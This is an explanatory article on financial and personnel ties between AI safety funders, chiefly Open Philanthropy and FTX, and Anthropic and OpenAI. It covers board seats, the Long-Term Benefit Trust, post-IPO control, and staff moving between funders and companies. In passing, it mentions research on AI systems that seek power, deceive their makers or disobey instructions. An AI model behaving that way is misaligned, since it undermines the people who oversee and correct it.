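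Keeping the deal in place turned out well for FTX's customers, though one could also argue that Anthropic should have returned the $500 million after FTX collapsed, as the Alignment Research Center did with its grant. Anthropic would presumably have taken back its shares in exchange, and the customers would have ended up about $836 million worse off. Nobody could have been sure of that in November 2022, when the shares might still have become worthless.

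A harder objection is that FTX's money paid for computers and researchers when Anthropic had few other backers, and the sale of the shares didn't undo that. This doesn't make Anthropic guilty of anything in 2021, but people who think the company has made the AI race more dangerous can fairly complain that FTX's customers financed it without their consent. Those who think Anthropic has made AI safer will see the financing as an accidental benefit of a crime.

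### Did FTX gain influence over Anthropic?

FTX gained very little formal influence over Anthropic. It had no votes and no board seat, so it had less say than Open Philanthropy got at OpenAI for $30 million. The sale contract lists an investors' rights agreement among the documents that governed the stake. Such agreements usually entitle large investors to information about a company's finances, but they don't let an investor decide how the company trains or releases its models.

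Informal influence is harder to rule out. An investor who has supplied 71% of a company's money, and who might lead its next funding round, can expect access to its executives. Neither Bankman-Fried nor Anthropic has said that he ever used such access to ask for anything. He had only about a year between signing the deal and FTX's bankruptcy, and Anthropic released no commercial product in that time.

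After the bankruptcy, Anthropic had more influence over FTX than FTX had over Anthropic, because the company could help choose who replaced FTX, its largest early investor. The contract refers to Anthropic's consent to the sale, and cryptonewz reports that Anthropic refused to consider Saudi buyers because of national security concerns.

### What should the field have noticed?

The fraud was hard to detect from outside, and it would be unfair to expect a small charity to find what professional investors had missed. But several of Alameda's early employees were effective altruists who quit in 2018 after disputes with Bankman-Fried over how he managed the firm. *Time* reported in 2023 that some of them had warned the movement's leaders that he was dishonest and reckless. Those leaders knew nothing about stolen deposits, which came later, but they had reason to look more closely at him before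 relying so heavily on his money.

Even without suspecting a crime, the field could also have seen that it depended on one recently made fortune in a notoriously volatile industry. Bankman-Fried publicly owned both an exchange and a trading firm that used it, a fairly glaring conflict of interest. A collapse in cryptocurrency prices, even without fraud, would have left many of the same grantees without funding, although the estate would have had a weaker case for recovering money from them.

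Grantees could have asked for payment in advance, kept some of it in reserve, or delayed hiring until it arrived. These precautions would have helped with unpaid grants but not with clawbacks, since a charity with a large reserve of FTX money had more to return. The only real protection against a clawback was to have other donors, and there were few. After the collapse, Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply to it for help, which saved some projects but left the field relying even more on one funder.

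## People linked to funders on the bodies that oversee OpenAI and Anthropic

Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy employee, was on Anthropic's board until 2024, although Open Philanthropy bought no shares in the company. Other people who had worked for Open Philanthropy, or for groups it funded, sat on OpenAI's board and on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body of outside trustees that now elects most of Anthropic's directors. FTX supplied most of Anthropic's early money but never had a seat on its board.

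These people held their positions on different terms, though critics often treat them all as the funder's agents. A funder's representative has a seat because the funder negotiated for it. Holden Karnofsky had such a seat at OpenAI under the 2017 grant. An associate has worked for the funder, or for something it funds, but other people chose them and the funder can't remove them. A disinterested trustee gets the job partly because they have no financial stake in the company.

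These differences have little legal effect, since a director owes loyalty to the organisation and not to whoever arranged the seat. They matter more for judging conflicts of interest, because someone who could lose a salary or grant by displeasing a funder has a stronger reason to please it than a former employee does.

### Toner and McCauley at OpenAI

Helen Toner, a former senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board in 2021, the year Karnofsky left it. By then she worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank started with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Some observers have guessed that Karnofsky recommended her as his successor. The published terms of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI gave it no right to name his successor, so Toner was an associate of the funder rather than its appointee, though her employer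 still relied on its money.

Tasha McCauley, a robotics entrepreneur, had joined OpenAI's board in 2018. She had also sat on the British board of Effective Ventures, which got much of its money from Open Philanthropy. Adam D'Angelo was a director of Asana, the software company that Dustin Moskovitz ran at the time, though critics rarely mention this link.

On 17 November 2023, these three and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave. Altman returned within days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

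Three of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman therefore had some link to Open Philanthropy or its main donor. However, the sworn evidence suggests that the case against him came from OpenAI's own executives. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct for the other three directors. At the Musk trial in May 2026, he testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth. Neither has any known tie to Open Philanthropy, and Sutskever had a great deal to lose. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* puts his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion by the time he testified.

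The jury also watched about an hour of Toner's video deposition. Lopatto (2026) reported in live coverage of the trial that Toner called building AI models "more like alchemy than chemistry" and thought OpenAI's safety board had become "somewhat less slapdash". *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (Axios, 2026) describes how Musk's lawyers used her testimony, along with Sutskever's and Murati's, to attack Altman's credibility.

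A law firm's review for OpenAI's new board concluded in March 2024 that Altman's dismissal came from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. This is some evidence against the idea that the directors were carrying out a safety funder's programme, but it is not conclusive, because trust and safety overlapped. Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes.

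Toner's work at CSET had caused friction a month before Altman's dismissal. A CSET paper she co-wrote praised Anthropic for holding back a model and compared OpenAI's conduct unfavourably. Altman complained that the paper hurt OpenAI, and Toner later accused him of misleading other directors to push her off the board. The comparison may have been fair, but Toner, an OpenAI director, had publicly praised a rival whose president was married to the co-founder of the foundation that had launched CSET.

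The directors' worst failure was unrelated to funders. Sutskever's memo relied heavily on what Murati had told him, and he admitted in a 2025 deposition that he didn't know whether anyone had followed up with the other people it named. He said the experience taught him the importance of firsthand knowledge.

### The call with Anthropic

In the same deposition, Sutskever testified that OpenAI's directors talked to Anthropic the weekend after the dismissal about a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. He said that Dario and Daniela Amodei were on the call, and that he was very unhappy about the idea but the other directors were a lot more supportive. The talks soon collapsed over what he called practical obstacles.

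Marketing AI Institute, a training company that covered the deposition, reports that Sutskever identified Toner as the person who suggested the merger, and that she disputed this on social media soon after the transcript came out. Sutskever's testimony was vaguer than that summary, since he said he didn't know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her.

| | Sutskever | Toner |
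|---|---|---|
| Form of the account | Deposition under oath, about two years later | Social media post |
| Her part in the merger idea | Among its strongest supporters on the board; unsure who made contact | Denies that she was pushing it |
| Stake in OpenAI | About $7 billion in 2026 | None |
| Reason to shade the story | Distance himself from a plan that would have ended OpenAI's independence | Rebut the charge that she tried to hand OpenAI to her former employer's friends |

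Sutskever gave his account under oath, which makes it more reliable on what he saw, such as who joined the call. The oath helps less in establishing who first thought of the merger, which he didn't claim to know.

If Toner did favour the merger, she could have had innocent reasons. Dario Amodei had led research at OpenAI and was an obvious candidate to run it, and OpenAI's Charter committed the company to help a safety-conscious rival in some circumstances. She would not have made any money from the merger. But Moskovitz owned Anthropic shares, and her former boss was married to Dario's sister, Daniela Amodei. A careful board would have asked its members to declare such ties and let a director without them decide. No public record shows whether OpenAI's board did so, and it was dealing with a staff revolt at the time.

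The revolt also showed that employees with a financial stake can defeat directors who have none. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo owned no OpenAI equity, which was meant to free them to act against the company's commercial interests, and they had the legal power to do so. The employees did own equity, and many were about to sell some of it in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. By threatening to leave, they got the decision reversed in five days.

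### Muehlhauser's seat at Anthropic

Luke Muehlhauser led grantmaking on AI governance and policy at Open Philanthropy while serving as an Anthropic director. He is the hardest case to classify because, unlike Toner, he still worked for the funder, but he wasn't formally its representative, since no published agreement entitled it to a seat.

After Anthropic's 2023 funding round, he served on its four-person board with Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, an investor at Spark Capital. The Amodeis are siblings, and he worked at the foundation that Daniela's husband had co-founded.

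His two jobs could easily conflict. As a grantmaker, he could fund groups that lobbied for stricter laws on companies like Anthropic, but as a director he owed the company loyalty. He also saw confidential plans that he couldn't use to decide those grants or share with grantees who would have wanted to know about them.

In May 2024, Anthropic announced that Muehlhauser was stepping down from its board to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy. He said more specifically that the seat conflicted with Open Philanthropy's growing work on policy advocacy. Anthropic says it supports sensible regulation, and the conflict is consistent with that. Even a company that sincerely favours regulation will disagree with some proposals, and a grantmaker on its board would have to choose sides each time.

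His resignation was the right remedy, but it came about three years into a conflict of interest that was visible from the start. Open Philanthropy also lost its closest view of the company when he left. Outsiders know of no decision that he changed there, or that Karnofsky changed at OpenAI.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic planned an oversight body as early as its 2021 funding round and set up the present trust in 2023. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which pays it nothing but lets it elect directors. Anthropic explained at the time that ordinary company law makes directors answer to shareholders, who have little reason to care about harm to everyone else. A trust that appoints most of the board would make those directors answer to people with no money at stake. It would stay out of daily business and focus on extreme events, such as a decision on whether to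 release a model that might be dangerous.

The trust has five seats with one-year terms. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, and the trustees have since chosen their own successors "in consultation with Anthropic", as the company said when Richard Fontaine joined. Trustees hold no equity, and the company pays them only for their time and service, according to Quartz (2026).

| Trustee | Term | Main job when appointed | Link to Open Philanthropy or its money |
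|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | 2023 | Chief executive of RAND, a research institute | Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023 and had funded CSET, which he founded |
| Paul Christiano | 2023–24 | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | Open Philanthropy funded the centre; he had been one of its technical advisers |
| Kanika Bahl | 2023–26 | Chief executive of Evidence Action, a global health charity | Good Ventures funded the charity on GiveWell's advice |
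| Zach Robinson | 2023–26 | Interim chief executive of Effective Ventures US | Former Open Philanthropy chief of staff; Open Philanthropy was a major funder of the group |
| Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | 2023– | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Former managing director of GiveWell, which has recommended grants to the initiative |
| Richard Fontaine | 2025– | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security | Open Philanthropy has funded the centre's AI work |
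| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January–August 2026 | President of the Carnegie Endowment | Carnegie hired Karnofsky in 2024 |
| Ben Bernanke | July 2026– | Fellow at the Brookings Institution; former chair of the Federal Reserve | No known personal link |
| Christopher Stubbs | October 2026– | Harvard physicist | No known personal link |

When Anthropic filed its S-1 in late October 2026, the trustees were Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs, and one seat was empty (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

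All five of the first trustees ran organisations that had received money from Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures. Muehlhauser was on the board that appointed them, and nobody has said publicly what part he played. The selection is easy to explain without favouritism, because Anthropic wanted people who took AI risk seriously or had run effective charities, and Open Philanthropy had funded a large share of both groups. The announcement named the trustees' employers but didn't say who funded those organisations.

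The links have since weakened a good deal. Bahl and Robinson left when Cuéllar joined, according to a summary of the announcement on Plushcap, a site that tracks company blogs. The two newest trustees have no obvious connection to effective altruism.

The trust also lost expertise when Matheny and Christiano, who knew the most about the dangers of AI, both left within a year. The trustees did not replace them with people from the same field. Mowshowitz thinks the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

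### Who controls Anthropic after the IPO

Anthropic's board has seven seats, and the trust elects four. Under the company's earlier charter, the trust could elect a majority from 24 May 2027 or from eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic had raised more than twice that sum by November 2024, but the trust's appointees became a majority only in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, had joined the board.

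The trust's appointees lost their majority a month later, when Jay Kreps, the first of them, resigned in May. His seat was still empty on 7 October (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). That left three trust appointees (Narasimhan, Reed Hastings of Netflix and Chris Liddell) and three other directors (Dario Amodei, his sister and Razavi). As chief executive, Amodei had the deciding vote in a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so during those months he could win a vote with the support of only his sister and Razavi.

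Control of Anthropic after the IPO depends on two shares, neither of which carries a right to profits. The trust holds the only Class T share. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the only Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters no matter how many ordinary shares Anthropic issues.

| Decision | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Electing and removing a majority of directors | The trust |
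| Electing the other directors | The founders' company |
| Shareholder proposals and other general votes | The founders' company |
| Daily management and strategy | Executives, supervised by the board |

Trustees have no authority over Anthropic's daily management or strategy (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026). They can advise, and can replace directors who ignore them. Anthropic must also notify the trust before taking certain major steps. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* report, says the trust can block important decisions. But the provisions Anthropic has made public require only notice, which would give the trustees time to act through the directors they appoint.

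Lichtenberg calculates that each founder could give away 98% of his or her shares and still have a say over the Class F share. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, that share's votes follow the split among ordinary shareholders. The share disappears once fewer than three founders have belonged to their company for 90 days. According to a Reuters report carried in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will then serve staggered three-year terms so that a hostile buyer can't replace the whole board at once.

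Because one body elects most of Anthropic's directors, Nasdaq treats it as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some listing rules. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors, whose members would otherwise have to be independent of management. By contrast, its safety and risk committee in October consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell, both elected by the trust.

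### When shareholders can overrule the trust

In 2023 Anthropic described its Long-Term Benefit Trust as an experiment and included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic's outside lawyers defended the design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), but neither they nor the company published the thresholds then.

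This secrecy made it impossible to judge whether the trust was independent, since a trust that shareholders can easily abolish will be careful not to annoy them. loops found no override in the charter in force before the IPO. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent, so loops inferred that the override was in the unpublished trust agreement. Another unpublished contract, the voting agreement, might have limited which directors the trust could appoint. On 22 October, four days before the S-1, Bilanz still described the trust's rules as undisclosed.

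Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the trust after the IPO if they act together. Employees other than the founders receive their own class of stock, Class E, which carries a vote on only a few matters. Outside investors have at most 49.9% of the general vote between them, so they can't assemble a majority, let alone a supermajority, without the founders.

This protects the trust from a fund manager who wants higher profits, but much less from the founders, whom the trust is most likely to need to restrain. They run the company, own about 240 million ordinary shares each, and would have to persuade only their own staff. OpenAI's employees reversed a board decision in 2023 by threatening to leave, and Anthropic's would also have a formal vote. One can defend this as a safeguard against a reckless or captured trust, particularly as the founders cannot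 act without their employees. But the trust's power is strongest when the founders are divided or the staff sides with the trustees.

### Is "financially disinterested" enough?

In the S-1, Anthropic describes the trust as "an independent body of financially disinterested trustees". This rules out trustees who own Anthropic equity, but still allows a trustee whose employer depends on a funder that owns Anthropic shares. Several trustees may have been in that position, depending on where Moskovitz and Cari Tuna hold their shares.

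The share price probably has very little influence on such a trustee, because the money involved is too little for the head of a large institution to risk their reputation over. If a lenient decision added 1% to Anthropic's value, a foundation with $7.7 billion of its shares, the highest public estimate for Good Ventures, would gain $77 million. At a 5% payout rate, it would give away $3.85 million more a year, and a think tank that receives 0.5% of its grants would get about $19,000 of that.

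Losing the funder's goodwill would cost far more, because a foundation unhappy with a grantee's chief executive can decline to renew a grant worth millions. The effect on a trustee's decisions is less clear, since Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) exists partly to reduce AI risk, and a trustee who wanted to please it might be stricter with Anthropic. No evidence shows that any trustee has voted with a funder in mind, though the trust doesn't publish its votes.

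Some trustees have treated non-financial ties as conflicts of interest. Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid potential conflicts with RAND's policy work, although he owned no Anthropic shares. Fontaine and Cuéllar later joined while running think tanks that also work on AI policy. The trustees haven't explained why the risk was disqualifying at RAND but acceptable at the other two think tanks, though they may have judged it differently for each institution.

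Another gap is that trustees can go on to work for Anthropic. Cuéllar left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, handling the company's policy problems (Dastin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*). He had been a trustee for about seven months. There is no sign that he went easy on the company in the hope of a job. But any trustee can now see that a job is possible, and requiring trustees to wait a year or two before working for Anthropic would be a small burden on the company.

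Stubbs has a more ordinary tie. Until shortly before his appointment, he was the senior adviser on generative AI to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, where he helped faculty members get access to AI models, including Anthropic's Claude, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). He is still on the faculty's AI committee. This is unlikely to impair his work on the trust, but it gives Harvard a reason to keep him out of decisions about which AI company to buy from.

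Nasdaq's rules for independent directors offer a more precise test than "disinterested". A charity's executive can't count as independent if the company's payments to that charity in a year exceed $200,000 or 5% of the charity's revenue, whichever is more. The rule doesn't cover trustees, and it ignores money from the company's shareholders, so a grant from Good Ventures wouldn't count toward the limit. Gifts from Anthropic would, and these could soon be much larger. Before the IPO, the company put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of its stock, into a fund that will donate to charities, among other things. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, notes that the fund is separate from the trust. But Shah, who chairs the trust, also runs a global health organisation that such a fund might well support.

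A sensible version of the test for trustees would count money from Anthropic, its fund and its large shareholders. Trustees would have to publish what their employers receive from each, and recuse themselves from decisions when the share is high. Excluding everyone above the limit would go too far, because a researcher who understands AI risk well enough to fill the trust's empty seat has very likely worked somewhere that Coefficient Giving funds.

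## Staff moves between AI safety funders and AI companies

Some people have left a safety funder to work for an AI company or its foundation, whereas board members and trustees usually keep their main jobs. The table lists the best-known moves.

| Date | Person | Left | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2021 | Catherine Olsson | Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories | Open Philanthropy, working on AI safety grants |
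| 2021 | Catherine Olsson | Open Philanthropy | Anthropic, as a researcher |
| After November 2022 | Avital Balwit | FTX Future Fund | Anthropic, where she became Dario Amodei's chief of staff |
| 2023 | Leopold Aschenbrenner | FTX Future Fund | OpenAI, working on alignment |
| April 2024, then January 2025 | Holden Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy | The Carnegie Endowment, then Anthropic |
| November 2025 | Joe Carlsmith | Open Philanthropy | Anthropic, working on Claude's character |
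| By September 2026 | Jacob Trefethen | Coefficient Giving | The OpenAI Foundation, working on life sciences |

Olsson's first move is the only one in the table from a company to a funder. There may be others, since nobody has published a full count and junior staff often change jobs without announcing it. The table also leaves out people who went from funders to nonprofits. In 2025, for example, Carlsmith's former colleague Tom Davidson joined the research group Forethought, and another, Lukas Finnveden, joined Redwood Research.

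Trefethen's case is the mildest, because he went to a charity, although its wealth is largely OpenAI shares, and his job doesn't require him to judge whether OpenAI's models are safe. In September, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million in grants for scientific datasets. Mahajan and Trefethen expect many medical breakthroughs to come from giving new AI models more data, which would presumably also make OpenAI's products more useful. Coefficient Giving still funds work on AI and disease, and its chief executive told Smith that the two organisations compare notes.

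### Karnofsky at Anthropic

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mathews and Goldman that Karnofsky, who is married to the company's president, was a "member of the technical staff" and reported to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer. He therefore didn't report directly to his wife or to his brother-in-law, Dario Amodei, although Kaplan worked under Amodei.

His main project was the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from February 2026, Karnofsky recalls working with METR, an evaluator, to develop and pitch the idea in 2023. He still worked at Open Philanthropy then. Anthropic adopted its first policy that September, and about a year later he began spending a lot of time advising the company on it. He had moved to Carnegie by that point. He kept his seat on Open Philanthropy's board when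 he left, so he may still have been a director of the funder while advising Anthropic.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) explains that the old policy defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require, and committed the company to pausing development if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic (2026) replaced it on 24 February with a version that drops this commitment and relies more on published risk reports, a safety roadmap and outside review. Karnofsky wrote that he had pushed for the change for about a year and had "led the way" in developing the new policy.

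Karnofsky gave several reasons. The next level of safeguards would probably have had to protect Anthropic's models from government-backed thieves. The company's leaders thought it reasonably likely that models would need those safeguards within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have them ready in time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or doing something nearly as drastic. He thought a pause by Anthropic alone would be a mistake, because other companies would carry on.

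He also argued that the evidence of danger could stay unclear for a long time. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on stronger safeguards because it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk they addressed was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that stopped work under those conditions might persuade nobody else to stop, and might appear to be raising a false alarm.

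These are serious arguments, and some of them predate Karnofsky's job at Anthropic. METR's 2023 introduction to responsible scaling policies already suggested an escape clause for companies whose rivals rushed ahead. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay critical of the change, points out that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments. Its main questions are how far Anthropic broke its promises and how far the company had benefited from people believing them.

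But Karnofsky's conclusion also suited his family's finances. In 2024 he said that nearly everything he advocated would lower the value of his wife's shares or leave it unchanged. Dropping a commitment to pause is hard to reconcile with that statement, since a pause of several years could cost Anthropic a great deal of money. He might reply that the commitment was never worth much because Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy. Even so, someone without a family stake in the company could have led the revision, which would have made the same arguments easier to trust.

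His own equity is a small part of this conflict. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports from the S-1 that Daniela Amodei's roughly 241.4 million shares include about 264,500 stock options and restricted stock units (shares promised to an employee after a certain time worked) held by her spouse. At the IPO price of $83, his would be worth at most $22 million, and less after he paid to exercise the options, while hers would be worth about $20 billion. He may hold more than the filing lists, because US rules count only options and units that a person can turn into shares within 60 days.

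One advantage of Karnofsky's job at Anthropic is that anyone who reads his defence of an Anthropic policy knows he works for the company. When he was at Open Philanthropy and Carnegie, people could mistake him for a disinterested expert.

### Favours, loyalty and expertise

A move from a funder to a company could affect the funder's work in at least three ways, and they call for different remedies.

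The hope of a job at an AI company can influence grantmakers before they move, even if they never get the job and there is no offer or agreement. For example, a grantmaker who would like to work at Anthropic may turn down a grant application from one of its harsher critics, or avoid saying something in public that would annoy its managers.

**Loyalty to old colleagues** mostly has an effect after someone has moved. Staff who remain at the funder may listen more sympathetically to a friend at Anthropic than to a stranger, or hesitate to fund a group that attacks the friend's work. Karnofsky has written that many Anthropic employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community", according to Transformer.

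**Expertise.** Someone who has spent years studying AI risk can be very useful to a company that creates it. For example, Anthropic's scaling policy gave many busy teams a shared goal, and Karnofsky advised them on how to meet it. He believes the policy made Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons than they would otherwise have been, though he is assessing his own work and is unsure whether the result justified all the effort.

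Outsiders can rarely tell these explanations apart, because a grantmaker who funds groups close to Anthropic and then joins the company may simply have admired it all along.

### Patent examiners and the law firms that hired them

In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) separated some of these explanations in another field. They studied examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office, who decide whether inventors get patents. Many examiners leave after a few years for better-paid jobs at law firms that file patent applications. By their figures, an examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000 after two years, while a patent attorney can start at up to $160,000.

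The economists linked just over a million decisions from 2001 to 2015 to the examiners who made them and the firms that later hired those examiners. The office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical unit, so an examiner can't pick easy applications from a favourite firm.

Their model starts from two equations:

*y* = *θx* + *η* + *ε*

*x* = *λℓ* + *κη* + *ν*

In the first equation, *y* is the patent protection an examiner gives a firm, *x* is how much the examiner wants to work there, and *η* and *ε* are what the examiner thinks the firm deserves. If *θ* is above zero, wanting a job makes the examiner more generous. In the second equation, *ℓ* is the firm's location and *ν* covers the examiner's other reasons for wanting to work there. The difficulty comes from *κ*, because if examiners want to work for firms whose applications already impress them, they will grant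 those firms more patents even if *θ* is zero. Using location avoids this problem, because an examiner may want to live in Chicago, but a Chicago address doesn't make an application better.

| Test | Result | Innocent explanation it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Applications from the firm that later hired the examiner | 12.6–17.6% more patents granted | The examiner was generous to everyone, or the firm did well with every examiner |
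| Applications from other firms in the same ZIP code, which didn't hire the examiner | 6.2–11% more granted | The examiner had a special liking for one firm |
| Years when firms hired many examiners, compared with years when they hired few | Larger effect in busy years | The examiner had a fixed taste for certain firms |
| Applications from firms near the examiner's old university | More granted by examiners who later left, but not by those who stayed | Good applications made the examiner want to join the firm |
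| How often later patents cited the ones granted to a future employer | 21–27% fewer citations | The firm's inventions were simply better |

The last result also suggests that expertise isn't the whole explanation, since examiners who were just good at recognising valuable inventions should not have approved weaker ones. The study provides little evidence about loyalty to old colleagues, because the examiners made all these decisions before they changed jobs. Tabakovic and Wollmann found no evidence of explicit deals, but they stress that an unspoken understanding, or even a social norm, would produce the same pattern.

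Evidence from other fields is mixed. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite studies that found no sign of capture among bank examiners. Law firms that defend companies against the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tend to hire its harsher lawyers, perhaps because toughness shows skill. Credit analysts give slightly higher ratings to companies they later join, but one study found that these analysts were more accurate overall. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) concludes that the effects vary by agency.

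### How much of this applies to grantmakers

The study's most useful finding for safety funders is that examiners also favoured firms that never hired them. If grantmakers behave the same way, a list of people who left for Anthropic would leave out much of the problem, because staff who hope to work there could be just as lenient. The temptation may also be stronger than for examiners, since AI companies can pay in equity and a foundation can't.

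But Anthropic doesn't apply to Coefficient Giving for grants. Any favour would be indirect, such as rejecting a critic's grant application or preferring mild policies to strict ones. Large grants also pass through several people, whereas supervisors mostly approved junior patent examiners' decisions without much checking.

The economists' method of ruling out personal taste is the hardest part of their study to apply to AI safety funders. Patent law firms are similar enough that few examiners would strongly prefer one for its own sake, but many people who care about safety join Anthropic because they think it is more careful than its rivals. If someone showed that grantmakers who later joined Anthropic had made grants that suited it, belief in the company would explain the pattern as well as ambition would.

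A similar study of grantmakers would probably fail because only a handful are known to have moved between funders and AI companies, funders don't assign applications to them at random, and grants have no measure of quality equivalent to a citation count.

### Carlsmith's case for joining Anthropic

Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy and led the team that studied its basic assumptions about AI. He mainly did research there, so any wish to please Anthropic would have shown up in his reports. Those reports, which are about AI systems that seek power or deceive their makers, don't obviously flatter a company that sells AI, although Anthropic's leaders worry about similar things.

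Carlsmith's team at Open Philanthropy aimed, among other things, to explain the organization's views well enough that a thoughtful person who didn't trust its staff could check the reasoning. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) explains his own move with some of the same openness. He joined Anthropic to help write the constitution that describes how Claude, its AI model, should behave.

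One argument against the job, which he addresses first, is that most of the danger from misaligned AI may come from systems that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions won't help much. He gives this some weight, but thinks that badly written instructions could also lead to catastrophe, and that instructions matter for other risks, such as people using AI to seize power.

He then considers whether safety-minded people should work at Anthropic. He thinks the company probably does more good than harm, because it can do things outsiders can't, such as testing safety methods on the most advanced models and setting an example for the industry. He writes that he feels "worse in the no-Anthropic case" when he imagines the AI industry without it. Two of his footnotes weaken this argument considerably. In one, he says the comparison should include what Anthropic's staff would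 otherwise be doing. In the other, he says Anthropic might be harmful precisely because it absorbs so much of the field's talent. He mostly accepts the concern about talent but goes to Anthropic anyway.

He also worried that an employer might limit what he could say. He and Anthropic agreed that he would need approval only for writing about his work there. He could publish anything else if he made clear that he was speaking for himself, though he would keep the communications team informally updated. Aschenbrenner's experience at OpenAI suggests why it helps to settle such terms in advance. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that he had received a warning after sending the board a memo about weak security, and that OpenAI later fired him. OpenAI denied that it fired him because of his concerns.

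Carlsmith did not want his move to Anthropic read as an endorsement. He wrote that the kind of AI Anthropic is building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic could play an important part in causing this. In his view, a wiser world would not let any company, including Anthropic, try to build superintelligence with current knowledge. He supported efforts to stop all companies at once, but justified working at Anthropic by arguing that the others will continue regardless.

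One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum called Carlsmith's post "a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and accused him of using convoluted reasoning to justify taking the job. The commenter thought he could have done more good by campaigning for an international treaty on AI. Another reader answered that Carlsmith had judged the arguments differently, which seems fair. Someone can think an industry shouldn't exist and still try to make one of its companies safer. But Carlsmith says little about how the job compares with the alternatives, only that he won't go into detail about what else he might have done.

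A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* raised a narrower objection that is harder to answer. The commenter, writing on a forum popular with AI safety researchers, asked why Carlsmith was comfortable accepting Anthropic shares when his evaluation of Claude's design might suggest that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith had promised to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or to see the shares lose their value, and he acknowledged that some risk of bias remained. Those arrangements make a loss bearable, but he would still prefer to avoid it. He also observes that an influential insider can affect the value of a company's shares more directly than an outside investor can. Declining the equity, or committing in advance to give it away, would have reduced the conflict of interest without stopping him from doing the work.

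### Would a cooling-off period help?

A cooling-off period makes people wait before they take certain jobs or contact their former colleagues on an employer's behalf. US law has several.

| Who | What the rule prevents | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Senior federal officials | Lobbying their former agency for someone else | One year, or longer for the most senior |
| Senior bank examiners | Taking pay from a bank they recently oversaw | One year |
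| Accounting firms | Auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief recently worked on its audit for the firm | One year |

Other rules require only disclosure. Chicago Booth's *Should we stop revolving door* cites a watchdog's count of 789 notices in five years from former SEC staff who intended to represent outside companies before the agency. Some filed within days of leaving.

No AI safety funder appears to have published a cooling-off rule for departing staff. Carlsmith started at Anthropic about two weeks after his last day at Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky's gap was about nine months, close to what the US rules require, but it did little to separate him from the company because he was married to Anthropic's president throughout and was advising the company before the gap ended.

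Tabakovic and Wollmann warn against treating their results as an argument for such bans. Talented people might not become examiners if they couldn't take the best jobs afterwards, and the prospect of those jobs may make examiners work harder. Both points apply to safety funders, which compete with AI companies for a small pool of experts. A ban would also be hard to enforce against Coefficient Giving's staff in San Francisco, because California law voids most contracts that stop people from working for a new employer.

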